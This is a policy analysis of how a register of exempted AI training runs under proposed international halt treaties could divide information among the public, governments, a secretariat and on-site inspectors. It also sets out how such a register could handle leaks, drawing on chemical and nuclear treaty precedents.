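A register of exempted training runs would probably need all four tiers of access. The public could see who holds each exemption, what it is for and roughly how much computation it allows. Other governments could also see the exact limit and the site's location. The secretariat could keep detailed test results, while the training code, data and weights would stay in the data centre, where inspectors could examine them.

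The two most detailed drafts of a halt treaty divide information differently, and neither includes a list of exemptions that outsiders can read. Their drafters had no AI treaty to use as a model. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the only binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's convention, which creates no obligations aimed at general-purpose models.

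### What the drafters wrote

One draft is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book is also by people at MIRI, and the drafts share much of their wording, but they differ on who should see a declared run.

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the book draft) creates an agency with a secretariat and a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the parties elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Its *Article IV* requires a party to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts, with all the training code and an estimate of the computation. Agency staff may study the data under supervision, with protections against copying. If the agency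 neither replies within 30 days nor asks for more time, the run may go ahead. The agency shares nothing about the run unless it determines that the run violates the treaty, in which case it must give every party enough information to judge whether a violation occurred.

Exceptions need a two-thirds vote of the Council. If that means ten of the 15 members, the elected members could approve an exemption even if all five permanent members objected. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept that.

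In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council starts with only those two countries. The treaty's technical body can authorise exceptions, but either country can veto them. For monitored runs, inspectors from both countries must be at the facility and must approve the training in writing before it starts. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and they may not remove data or storage devices. The technical body then gives both governments everything it receives or produces, unfiltered.

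| | Book draft | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves an exemption? | Two-thirds of a 15-member Council | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it |
| Who sees a declared run? | Agency staff | The technical body, the United States and China |
| When do other parties learn of it? | When the agency finds a violation | At no set point, though the Council may brief parties that it invites to its discussions |
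| What can the public learn? | Test details, if the Director-General thinks their release may be needed to reduce the risk of human extinction | The same, but apparently subject to a veto |

Both drafts are vague about exempted runs, which would be the largest they permit. The exception clauses refer to "activities" such as medical technology, so the Council could approve a whole field once and allow dozens of runs without another vote. The book draft's reporting duty and secrecy rule cover only runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft leaves open what the agency would do with a report on a larger one. A register that listed each run separately would close both gaps.

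The MIRI draft also gives its members very unequal rights. If a French laboratory trained a medical model, American and Chinese inspectors would both read its code, while France would have no automatic right to learn about an American run. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who has power over AI. They also expect the United States and China to insist on checking everything themselves, which seems right. But a French company might reasonably object to those two governments, above all others, reading its code.

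### Three tests

Three questions can settle the tier for most items in an entry:

1. Who cannot do their job without it?
2. How much harm would a leak do?
3. Could inspectors examine it on site instead of keeping a copy?

For example, a government needs the address where a run is taking place to decide whether to demand an inspection. It also needs to know whether the code matches the declared purpose, but an inspector can read the code and report the answer, so the government does not need the code itself.

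The harm a leak would cause mainly determines the label, such as the OPCW's Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected, but it should also limit what goes to all the parties. Restricted IAEA reports on Iran often reach journalists the day member states receive them, and an AI register would interest journalists at least as much. A host should therefore assume that anything it sends to every government will eventually be published, so the party-only tier suits information whose publication would be unwelcome but bearable.

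### What the public would see

Outsiders can catch false entries only if they know what the host has claimed. Suppose an engineer leaves a company that holds an exemption for medical imaging, knowing that her old team was training a general-purpose model. If the register shows the company's name and the purpose, she can see that something is wrong. Both drafts would protect her from retaliation and void any non-disclosure agreement that stopped her from reporting it, but those protections would help her much less if she didn't know what her former employer had declared.

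The public entry could therefore give the host country, the company, a one-line purpose, a range for the computation (such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP) and the dates of approval and expiry. A range makes it harder for a rival to work out the exact size of another company's run by subtraction. The OPCW does not name the companies behind Schedule 1 declarations, but frontier AI has so few developers that withholding their names would not hide much.

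The European Union has written rules for an AI register with a public part and a closed part, although it covers finished systems, not training runs. The EU's AI Act requires companies to register AI systems for "high-risk" uses, such as in schools, law enforcement and the management of workers. According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the public will be able to read most of the database. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* explains that systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and national market surveillance authorities can read. Entries about tests in real-world conditions are also limited to these authorities unless the company consents to publication.

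Some companies that sell systems for these uses conclude that their product is not high-risk and is therefore exempt from the stricter rules, but they must still register it. The Commission proposed dropping this duty, which pleased industry, but civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU kept the duty, Pinsent Masons reported. The database will therefore be, in part, a list of companies that have claimed an exemption.

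The EU's registration database does not exist yet. Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission would set it up only in the second half of 2027. The 2026 amendments postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But they did not postpone a separate article on registration, so companies may have been required since August 2026 to register in a database that has not been built. The EU's rules are useful as a design, but nobody has experience running them.

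The EU's secure section hides whole entries because of the sector they belong to, so the public cannot tell how many there are. If an exemption register had the same rule, a government could hide a run from the public entirely by calling it police work. It would be better to hide only the sensitive parts of each entry.

### What the other parties would see

The other governments could receive the full statement of purpose, the exact limit on computation, the site's address, the number of chips, the planned dates, the conditions of the exemption and a summary of the test results.

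MIRI's drafters suggest that rivals could exchange most of this information. In an appendix on steps towards a treaty, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China make confidential disclosures to each other every year about their most important AI systems. The disclosures would cover each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not weights or algorithms. The two countries would also notify each other before major training runs. All of this would happen well before they agreed any limits on training.

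The address is the most sensitive item on the list because a saboteur could use it. Under both drafts the secretariat would already know it, since parties must register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, with its location and serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents on their own. An exempted run might use only 2,000, so sending the address to every party could reveal the site to some that did not know about it. But without the address, a party would have little chance of demanding a challenge inspection at the right building.

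Both drafts let the agency tell parties which tests it ran and summarize the results. Under *Article XIII* of the If Anyone Builds It draft, no party gets access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment needed to play it back.

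An AI register should probably share less than that. Flight data showed the other side how a missile performed without giving it the missile. Detailed AI test results might include the exact instructions that drew out a dangerous ability, and someone could try them on a different model. Other hosts could also study the tests and train their own models to pass them.

### What the secretariat and the site would keep

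The secretariat would need its inspectors' notes, the detailed test results, fine-grained records of computer use, and the hashes of the code, data and weights, though the hashes would be of little use if stolen.

Both drafts would let the agency hold much more. It could request copies of the model saved during training, including the finished version, and in the book draft it also receives all the training code. Over time it would collect models from every party, and that collection would be a very attractive target for thieves. But both drafts also allow the agency to run its tests at a monitored data centre instead of its own facilities, so inspectors could test an exempted model at the host's data centre and the agency would not need a copy.

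If the code, data and weights stay on site, the host keeps any evidence against itself, as a state does when its nuclear design documents stay on its premises. An AI treaty could require the host to store a sealed copy of all three for several years after the run. Comparing the copy with the hashes in the secretariat's files would reveal any substitution, and the treaty could treat a missing or altered copy as a violation in itself.

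The on-site rule would apply to inspectors, not to the owner. A company that trains a medical model will want to sell it to hospitals, and conditions in the exemption could limit where the company may run the model.

| Item | Typical label | Who has access? | Reason | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the exemption | Unclassified | Public | Nobody can question a run they have never heard of | OPCW notes on Schedule 1 declarations |
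| Holder | Unclassified | Public | Whistleblowers need a name, and few companies could stay anonymous | The EU database; the OPCW publishes countries only |
| Purpose | Unclassified in one line, Restricted in full | Public for one line, parties for the rest | Governments have to compare the run with its justification | Schedule 1 declarations |
| Computation | Unclassified as a range, Restricted as a figure | Public for the range, parties for the figure | An exact figure helps rivals estimate capacity | Schedule 1 quantities |
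| Site | Protected | Parties | A government must know where to request an inspection | Schedule 1 declarations; START I site data |
| Evaluation results | Protected in summary, Highly Protected in detail | Parties for the summary, secretariat for the detail | Details could help others misuse models or cheat on tests | IAEA conclusions; START I shared more |
| Training code | Highly Protected | Inspectors on site | A reader could copy the methods | Process diagrams at chemical plants |
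| Training data | Highly Protected | Inspectors on site | The host may have no right to share it | Nuclear design documents kept on state premises |
| Weights | Highly Protected | Inspectors on site | A copy works as well as the original | None close; the design-document rule is the nearest |

In the register, as at the OPCW, a high confidentiality label need not mean that few parties have access. A military site's address might carry the top label and still go to every party.

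### A medical run

Suppose a Swedish company wants to use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a system that reads medical scans. It has 2,000 H100 chips, which would take about 58 days if each averaged 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training is due to start on 1 June.

On 1 March the Swedish government sends its declaration to the secretariat. Inspectors visit the data centre, read the code, sample the data and record the hashes. They find that the company also wants to use some ordinary text so that the system can write reports for doctors. The secretariat recommends a condition limiting non-medical text to 20 billion words. It sets a fixed number because even a small percentage of a very large dataset could be a lot of text.

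Every party then receives the full entry, and the Council votes on it. Because Council members would get the same information as everyone else, the great powers could not use their permanent seats to learn more than other countries. The public entry appears after the vote and lists Sweden, the company's name, "diagnosis from medical scans", a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP and an expiry date.

On 20 June a former employee tells the Brazilian government that the company has added a huge collection of web pages. Brazil can see from the entry that this would break the condition on text. Both drafts give Sweden 36 hours to acknowledge a formal query and five days to answer it. Meanwhile, the inspectors compare the data in use with the hashes they recorded in March. If they do not match, the agency can order a pause on 25 June, with more than half of the run left.

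If the data do match, Brazil and the other parties learn that too. The run ends in late July, having used 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors test the finished model at the data centre for general abilities that a scan reader should not have. The parties receive the final compute figure and a summary of the tests. The Swedish government must also tell them if the company later wants to train the model further.

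The weakest point in this example is the date of Brazil's tip. If the employee had come forward in August, the company would already have had the model, and the treaty could only have restricted its use.

### A military run

Suppose the United States wants to use the same amount of computation at a military data centre for a system that analyses satellite images. It would have reasons to refuse the secretariat's inspectors under either draft. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would pass everything it learned to China, which could also veto the exemption. Under the book draft, the agency could keep the details confidential, but the United States would need ten votes on the Council and might have to describe the project to win them.

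Both drafts would let the agency vary its checks according to how sensitive a site is for national security. In the MIRI draft, sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that different rules for different sites might look unfair. They still think the agency must be able to check that such sites are not being used for dangerous AI.

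Some checks would reveal little about the project. Inspectors could count the chips and monitor the building's power supply. A cap on chips and running time also caps the computation, whatever the chips are working on. An automated test inside protected hardware could confirm that training started from random numbers and not from an existing general model, and report only yes or no.

None of these checks would show what the model was for, so the other parties would have to rely on the host's promise, as they would if a military run followed the submarine-fuel rules.

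If a host would not let the secretariat's inspectors read the code on site, the parties could refuse the exemption. They could instead accept a basic entry with the host's name, a broad purpose and the limit, provided the host allowed the automated checks. Refusal fits the drafters' reasoning better. They set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because they cannot predict what larger runs will produce, and a promise about purpose does not reduce that uncertainty.

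Refusal would also be harder to enforce. The United States might train the system in secret, or withdraw after giving the 12 months' notice that the MIRI draft requires. If the parties decided they had to accept military runs, they could at least allow each country only one at a time and tell every party that each run existed. Hiding the host's name would be pointless, because so few countries could host such a run.

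### Rules between the tiers

The host should choose the labels, as under the OPCW's policy, but the treaty should fix who receives each item. A host that marked its whole entry Highly Protected would then tighten the rules for storing it but would not change who receives it. The labels could also expire, perhaps two years after a run ends, unless the host gave a reason to renew them.

The parties should receive entries without having to ask. The OPCW sends out declarations twice a year, which would be too slow for a 58-day run, so the secretariat would have to send each entry before the vote and each change as it happened. Changes would include a higher limit, a new site, a pause, and the final total. Both drafts let the agency approve small modifications in advance, such as a different training schedule, and the secretariat would not need to share those. Decisions about how to count computation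 should go to every party and the public, however technical they look. Similar private decisions, about which uranium counted towards a limit, caused much of the trouble over the Iran deal.

When should suspicion override secrecy? In the book draft, the agency first determines that a run violates the treaty and then gives the parties the information to decide whether it did. By that stage the run may be over, and the parties have had no chance to notice something that the agency missed. A better rule would release information in steps:

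- When the agency orders a pause, every party learns of the order and the reason for it.
- When a party raises a formal concern, it receives the host's answer and the inspectors' conclusion on the disputed point.
- When the Council finds a violation, every party receives the evidence, except for code, data and weights.

The exception in the last step would have to apply even after a proven violation. If a host trained a forbidden model, sending the weights to the other parties as proof would give them all that model. Instead, inspectors from several countries could examine the model together at the site and sign a joint statement.

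Some body must also be able to take each step against the host's wishes. Under *Article X* of If Anyone Builds It, a majority of the Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must admit the team within 24 hours. The MIRI draft requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centre. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions, which seem to include releasing test results to the public. Among the parties to that draft, the two countries with the most advanced AI would have the strongest protection against exposure.

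### Two objections

Companies and their governments would be the first to complain that the party-only tier exposes secrets to rivals, and to some extent it does. A competitor that learned from its government that a Swedish company was using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on medical scans, with 2,000 chips and a finishing date in July, would know a good deal about the company's plans. Governments do pass on such information, and no treaty body could easily detect this.

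But the competitor would not learn how the system worked, because the code, data and weights would stay in Sweden. Much of the rest would come out anyway through job advertisements, power contracts and press releases. The company would also get permission to train above the limit, which the treaty denies to everyone else, so it is reasonable to ask for some openness in return. A company that considers even its purpose and its limit too sensitive to share does not have to apply.

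The register could instead send entries only to the United States and China. There would be fewer leaks with two readers than with 190, but these two would be best able to use what they learned. Other governments would have to rely on them to report each other's violations, and either might keep quiet about an ally's violations or agree to ignore one run in exchange for silence on another.

The opposite complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the secretariat-only and on-site tiers require governments to trust inspectors blindly. If an inspector misreads the code, takes a bribe or gives in to pressure from a powerful host, the other parties will receive a false conclusion and have no copy of the evidence.

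The treaty could reduce the risk by sending a second team, from different countries, to repeat a random sample of inspections without seeing the first team's results. If the second team rechecked one run in five, a corrupt inspector who falsified three reports would have about a 49% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8³). The parties could also publish the inspection methods, and each government could compare the secretariat's conclusions with its own intelligence, as both drafts expect it to do.

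These measures would most help countries with large intelligence services. The MIRI draft would answer the objection for the United States and China by giving both governments all the agency's information, but every other country would have to trust those two governments instead of the inspectors. A small country would still have to rely on others to say what was in the code. With the party-only entry, it would at least know which run to ask about, where it was and what the host had promised.

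## What should happen when an AI register leaks?

An AI treaty should have its leak procedure ready before the first leak. The OPCW has the most detailed rules to copy, but its Douma inquiry took seven months, while the Swedish company's medical run would last only 58 days. Even the OPCW's three-month deadline for a progress report would fall after that run ended. The IAEA's rules can't be copied because they are unpublished.

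The procedure below is a proposal based on what went well or badly in the chemical and nuclear cases. The "holder" is the company or laboratory whose exempted run the leak concerns. The panel is a standing body like the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission, but with its own investigators.

| Leak | Who investigates? | First step to protect the holder | What do the other parties learn? | Can anything undo the harm? |
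|---|---|---|---|---|
| An entry comes out early | The secretariat's auditors, from access logs | Publish the public part the same day | Which document is out | There is little to undo |
| A government passes on another party's entry | The panel | The suspected government may read entries only at the secretariat's offices | At once, that a leak occurred; later, who was responsible | No, though money may help |
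| An inspector discloses a disputed finding | The panel for the disclosure, a new inspection team for the finding | The inspector loses access to the holder's files | The disagreement, then the new team's conclusion | A wrong finding can be corrected, but copied code cannot be recalled |
| Thieves take technical files | The host country's police and security services, with the secretariat | Disconnect the affected systems and warn other holders | Within hours, what the thieves took | No |

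### An entry that comes out early

Suppose a newspaper prints the Swedish company's entry four days before the Council votes on it. Much of the entry would have become public after the vote anyway, just as the IAEA's Board has released a report on Iran a week after journalists got it. If every host agrees to early publication when it applies for an exemption, the secretariat could publish the public part of the entry that afternoon instead of spending the four days asking for consent.

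Checking the access logs would be enough to investigate a leak. The OPCW's policy makes the Director-General personally responsible for directing every breach investigation, and an agency whose reports leak as often as the IAEA's would have several investigations a year.

The Iran deal is the best argument for responding to a leak quickly. American officials could not defend the exemptions because the conditions attached to them were confidential too. If the leaked Swedish entry mentioned ordinary text in the training data, readers might assume the company was building a chatbot. The secretariat should then be able to publish the 20-billion-word limit, a condition that would normally go only to the parties.

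### A government that passes on another's entry

In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read out part of a confidential laboratory report from the OPCW's work on the Skripal poisoning, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026). The laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and Lavrov wrongly suggested that BZ, rather than a nerve agent, had poisoned the Skripals. A few days later the OPCW explained that the BZ was in a control sample, included to check the laboratories' work.

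The OPCW had to reveal a little more confidential information to correct the impression, and it was right to do so. An AI secretariat should also be free to add, within days and without a Council vote, any context a selective leak leaves out.

The secretariat could word each government's copy slightly differently to identify which of the 190 governments leaked it. This works only if the leaker quotes the text. Otherwise, the evidence is usually thin. For example, Al-Bab notes that Russia sent the OPCW a letter on 26 April 2019 that made points about the Douma cylinders very similar to those in the engineering assessment, which did not appear online until May. Russia may have had the document, but its experts could have made similar points from the same photographs.

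A government suspected of a leak should still be able to read entries, because it needs them to check on the other parties. Requiring its diplomats to read them at the secretariat's offices, without taking copies, would protect holders during the inquiry. If that government sits on the Council, it should have no vote on the case.

Under the OPCW's policy, when a breach involves only governments, the Director-General informs the governments concerned, so the others may keep sharing declarations with one that leaks. An AI panel should instead give its finding to every party. That would protect future entries, but a rival company that had learned the Swedish run's finishing date would still know it.

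### An inspector who disputes a finding

The Douma inquiry found that two inspectors had broken confidentiality rules, but it did not examine the engineering dispute. An AI treaty should require two inquiries at once. If an inspector gives training data to a university friend because she thinks an exempted medical run is a cover for training a general model, a panel would investigate what she disclosed. Meanwhile, inspectors from countries that took no part in the first visit would re-examine the code and data, within perhaps ten days. She would lose access to the files but keep her pay, and the new team would have to interview her.

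Brendan Whelan, the "Inspector B" of the OPCW's report, has given new evidence about Douma. Whelan (2026) says he wrote to the Director-General in March 2019 to object that the final report omitted the opinion of German toxicologists, and got no answer. A letter that June reminded him of his secrecy agreement but did not address his points. He says he later learned of an internal email telling two staff members that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person".

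This is one side's account, published in an outlet that has campaigned for Whelan. Al-Bab points out that Whelan's draft report had not ruled out a chemical attack. But Whelan says the OPCW itself submitted the email as evidence in a legal case, which makes it harder to dismiss.

A treaty body could require its managers to answer any written dissent within ten days, with reasons, and to send the parties a version without the holder's secrets. An answer might not have satisfied Whelan, but it would at least have given governments the OPCW's reasoning before they saw the leaked papers. A government could abuse the rule by encouraging one of its nationals on the staff to object to everything, so a dissent should not pause a run unless the new team finds something wrong.

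### Stolen files

Dutch counter-intelligence caught the Russian officers outside the OPCW's headquarters in 2018, and an AI register's secretariat would be no better placed than the OPCW to investigate such people itself. The host country's security services should lead the investigation, and the secretariat should open its records to them. If the host country is a suspect, the panel could ask another country's specialists to help.

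Everyone else needs to know quickly because the stolen item may be a working model. Other holders may use the same software and have the same weakness, and other governments can look for signs that someone is running the model.

Inspectors might not find a stolen model, because it could run on chips that nobody has to declare. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets anyone hold up to 16 H100 chips undeclared. Together these have 1,280 GB of memory, which is enough to run a model with a trillion weights. They could also train it further for about a week before the draft required anyone to report the training.

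### Who should investigate the secretariat?

The OPCW's Director-General both investigates and punishes the organisation's staff, and can punish former staff without asking the Joint Disciplinary Committee for a recommendation.

Whelan's case suggests the harm this can do. The OPCW censured him and, by his account, barred him from working there again. He appealed to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. According to Al-Bab, the judges agreed in late 2025 that the OPCW had not followed due process, and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had first sought. The case did not concern what happened in Douma, but people who think rebels staged the attack presented it as a vindication. A fairer procedure would have denied them that opportunity.

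The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission has rules on independence that would suit an AI panel. Its members may not hold any other office in the organisation or have financial ties to it, and they take no direction from the secretariat. But the commission settles disputes that governments bring. An AI panel would also need its own investigators, and the accused, the holder and any dissenting inspector would need the right to bring a case.

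All the parties should elect the panel, because it needs to be independent of the United States and China as well as of the Director-General. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, those two governments appoint the Director-General together and can recall that person, so a panel they also picked would answer to them too. Holders might object that a panel lets more people read their secrets. To limit this, only three members should sit on each case, and they should read the technical files on site.

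### Who pays?

The OPCW is not liable for its staff's breaches, but American companies can claim from their own government. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets a firm sue the United States if the actions of an OPCW inspector amount to taking its property without compensation. It works like this:

1. The firm gives a year's notice, and the government uses the year to seek redress through diplomacy.
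2. In court, the firm presents initial evidence that somebody disclosed or took its confidential information without authorisation because of what an OPCW official did.
3. The government then has to disprove the claim. The judges consider, among other things, what the information was worth and whether the technology turned up elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.
4. If the government loses, it tries to recover the money. Its means include sanctions of at least ten years on the inspector and on foreign companies that knowingly helped, and at least five years on a government that did so, unless the president waives the sanctions on that government.

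There is no well-known case of a firm winning under this law, but it is still a better model for an AI treaty than making the treaty body pay, because leaking one laboratory's training code could cause losses larger than the OPCW's annual budget of less than €100 million. A treaty could require every host government to compensate its own companies and then claim the money from whichever party was at fault.

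A leak would be difficult to prove. If a rival starts using the Swedish company's training method six months after an inspection, it may have stolen the method or worked it out independently, as AI researchers often do. A government that has to pay for leaks also has a reason to keep inspectors away from anything valuable. The treaty would therefore have to set the inspectors' access rights separately, so that a government could not restrict them to reduce what it might owe. Compensation would go to the company, although a stolen model could endanger everybody else.

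### Would the draft treaty protect a dissenting inspector?

Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues protects anyone who, in good faith, gives the treaty's bodies or a party credible information about a violation or another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as family members at risk. The parties must prevent retaliation such as dismissal, prosecution or visa cancellation, and must offer asylum. The technical body must run confidential reporting channels, which may be anonymous, and may reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary.

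The same article requires the division that receives these reports to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. Protecting them usually doesn't conflict with acting on a report. If an engineer reports hidden chips, for example, the technical body can send inspectors without publishing her name or her employer's code.

The draft treaty's protection of whistleblowers' identities conflicts with its sharing rule when an engineer in the United States or China reports a laboratory, because the technical body must share everything with those two governments. A Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese laboratory would apparently go to Beijing, and the draft leaves open whether the protection of her identity takes priority. Removing her name might not be enough if only four people knew what she reported. The treaty should exempt whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule until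 inspectors have reached the site.

An inspector who disagrees with an official finding has only partial protection:

| What the inspector does | Does the draft protect her? |
|---|---|
| Tells the technical body or a government that an approved run is really a prohibited one | Probably, since she is reporting a violation |
| Tells them that a finding of violation is wrong | Probably not, since she is reporting that no violation occurred |
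| Tells a journalist, a website or a university friend | No, since none of them is a treaty body or a party |

Henderson's assessment would fall in the second row, because it tended to clear the Syrian government. A treaty that protects inspectors only when they make accusations would give them a reason to keep quiet about evidence of innocence.

The ban on retaliation also binds the parties, but the inspector works for the technical body. If that body dismissed her, national courts might have no jurisdiction, and she would need an independent tribunal. The outcome there can depend heavily on who decides whether she counts as a whistleblower. Francesco Zambon, an official of the World Health Organization (WHO), said he was demoted and isolated after the WHO put a report online and withdrew it less than 24 hours later. The WHO's own appeal board thought he was most likely entitled to whistleblower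 protection, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*, but the ILO tribunal did not recognise him as a whistleblower.

The protection may be too broad for those it does cover. Because a report to "a Party" qualifies, a British inspector could perhaps hand a Swedish company's training code to the British government and claim protection.

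The treaty could protect the inspector for disclosing her conclusion, but not for copying confidential material. She would first report through the internal channel, whatever her evidence showed. If nobody answered within ten days, she could tell any government what she believed and where the evidence was, but she could not give it code, data or weights. That would be enough for a government to demand a challenge inspection.

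### Leaving less to steal

Scher and colleagues recommend that the technical body avoid collecting sensitive information where it can. But if the body used its right to request copies of models and stored one from each of twenty hosts on the same system, a single break-in could expose all twenty.

Central stores attract skilled attackers. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary announced tighter protection for sensitive court documents after sophisticated and persistent cyberattacks on its electronic case management system. Most documents in that system are public and some are sealed, roughly the mix an AI register would have. The judiciary did not say in the announcement what the attackers had obtained.

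This is another reason to keep technical files on site. Thieves can attack a host's data centre too, but they would get only one company's model, which the company has to guard anyway.

The draft also requires a log of who looks at the data from a monitored run, and exempted runs should have one too. If the log for an official file shows that only three people opened it, investigators can interview three people instead of thirty. Logs would not have traced the Douma assessment, though, which Inspector A wrote himself and sent from a private email account.

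The public part of each entry should come out on the day of the vote, before anyone has a reason to leak it. If the Iran deal's commission had published its decisions in January 2016, the September report would have contained little new. Someone who leaked the Swedish entry after the vote could reveal only the details meant for the parties, such as the site's address and the exact computation.
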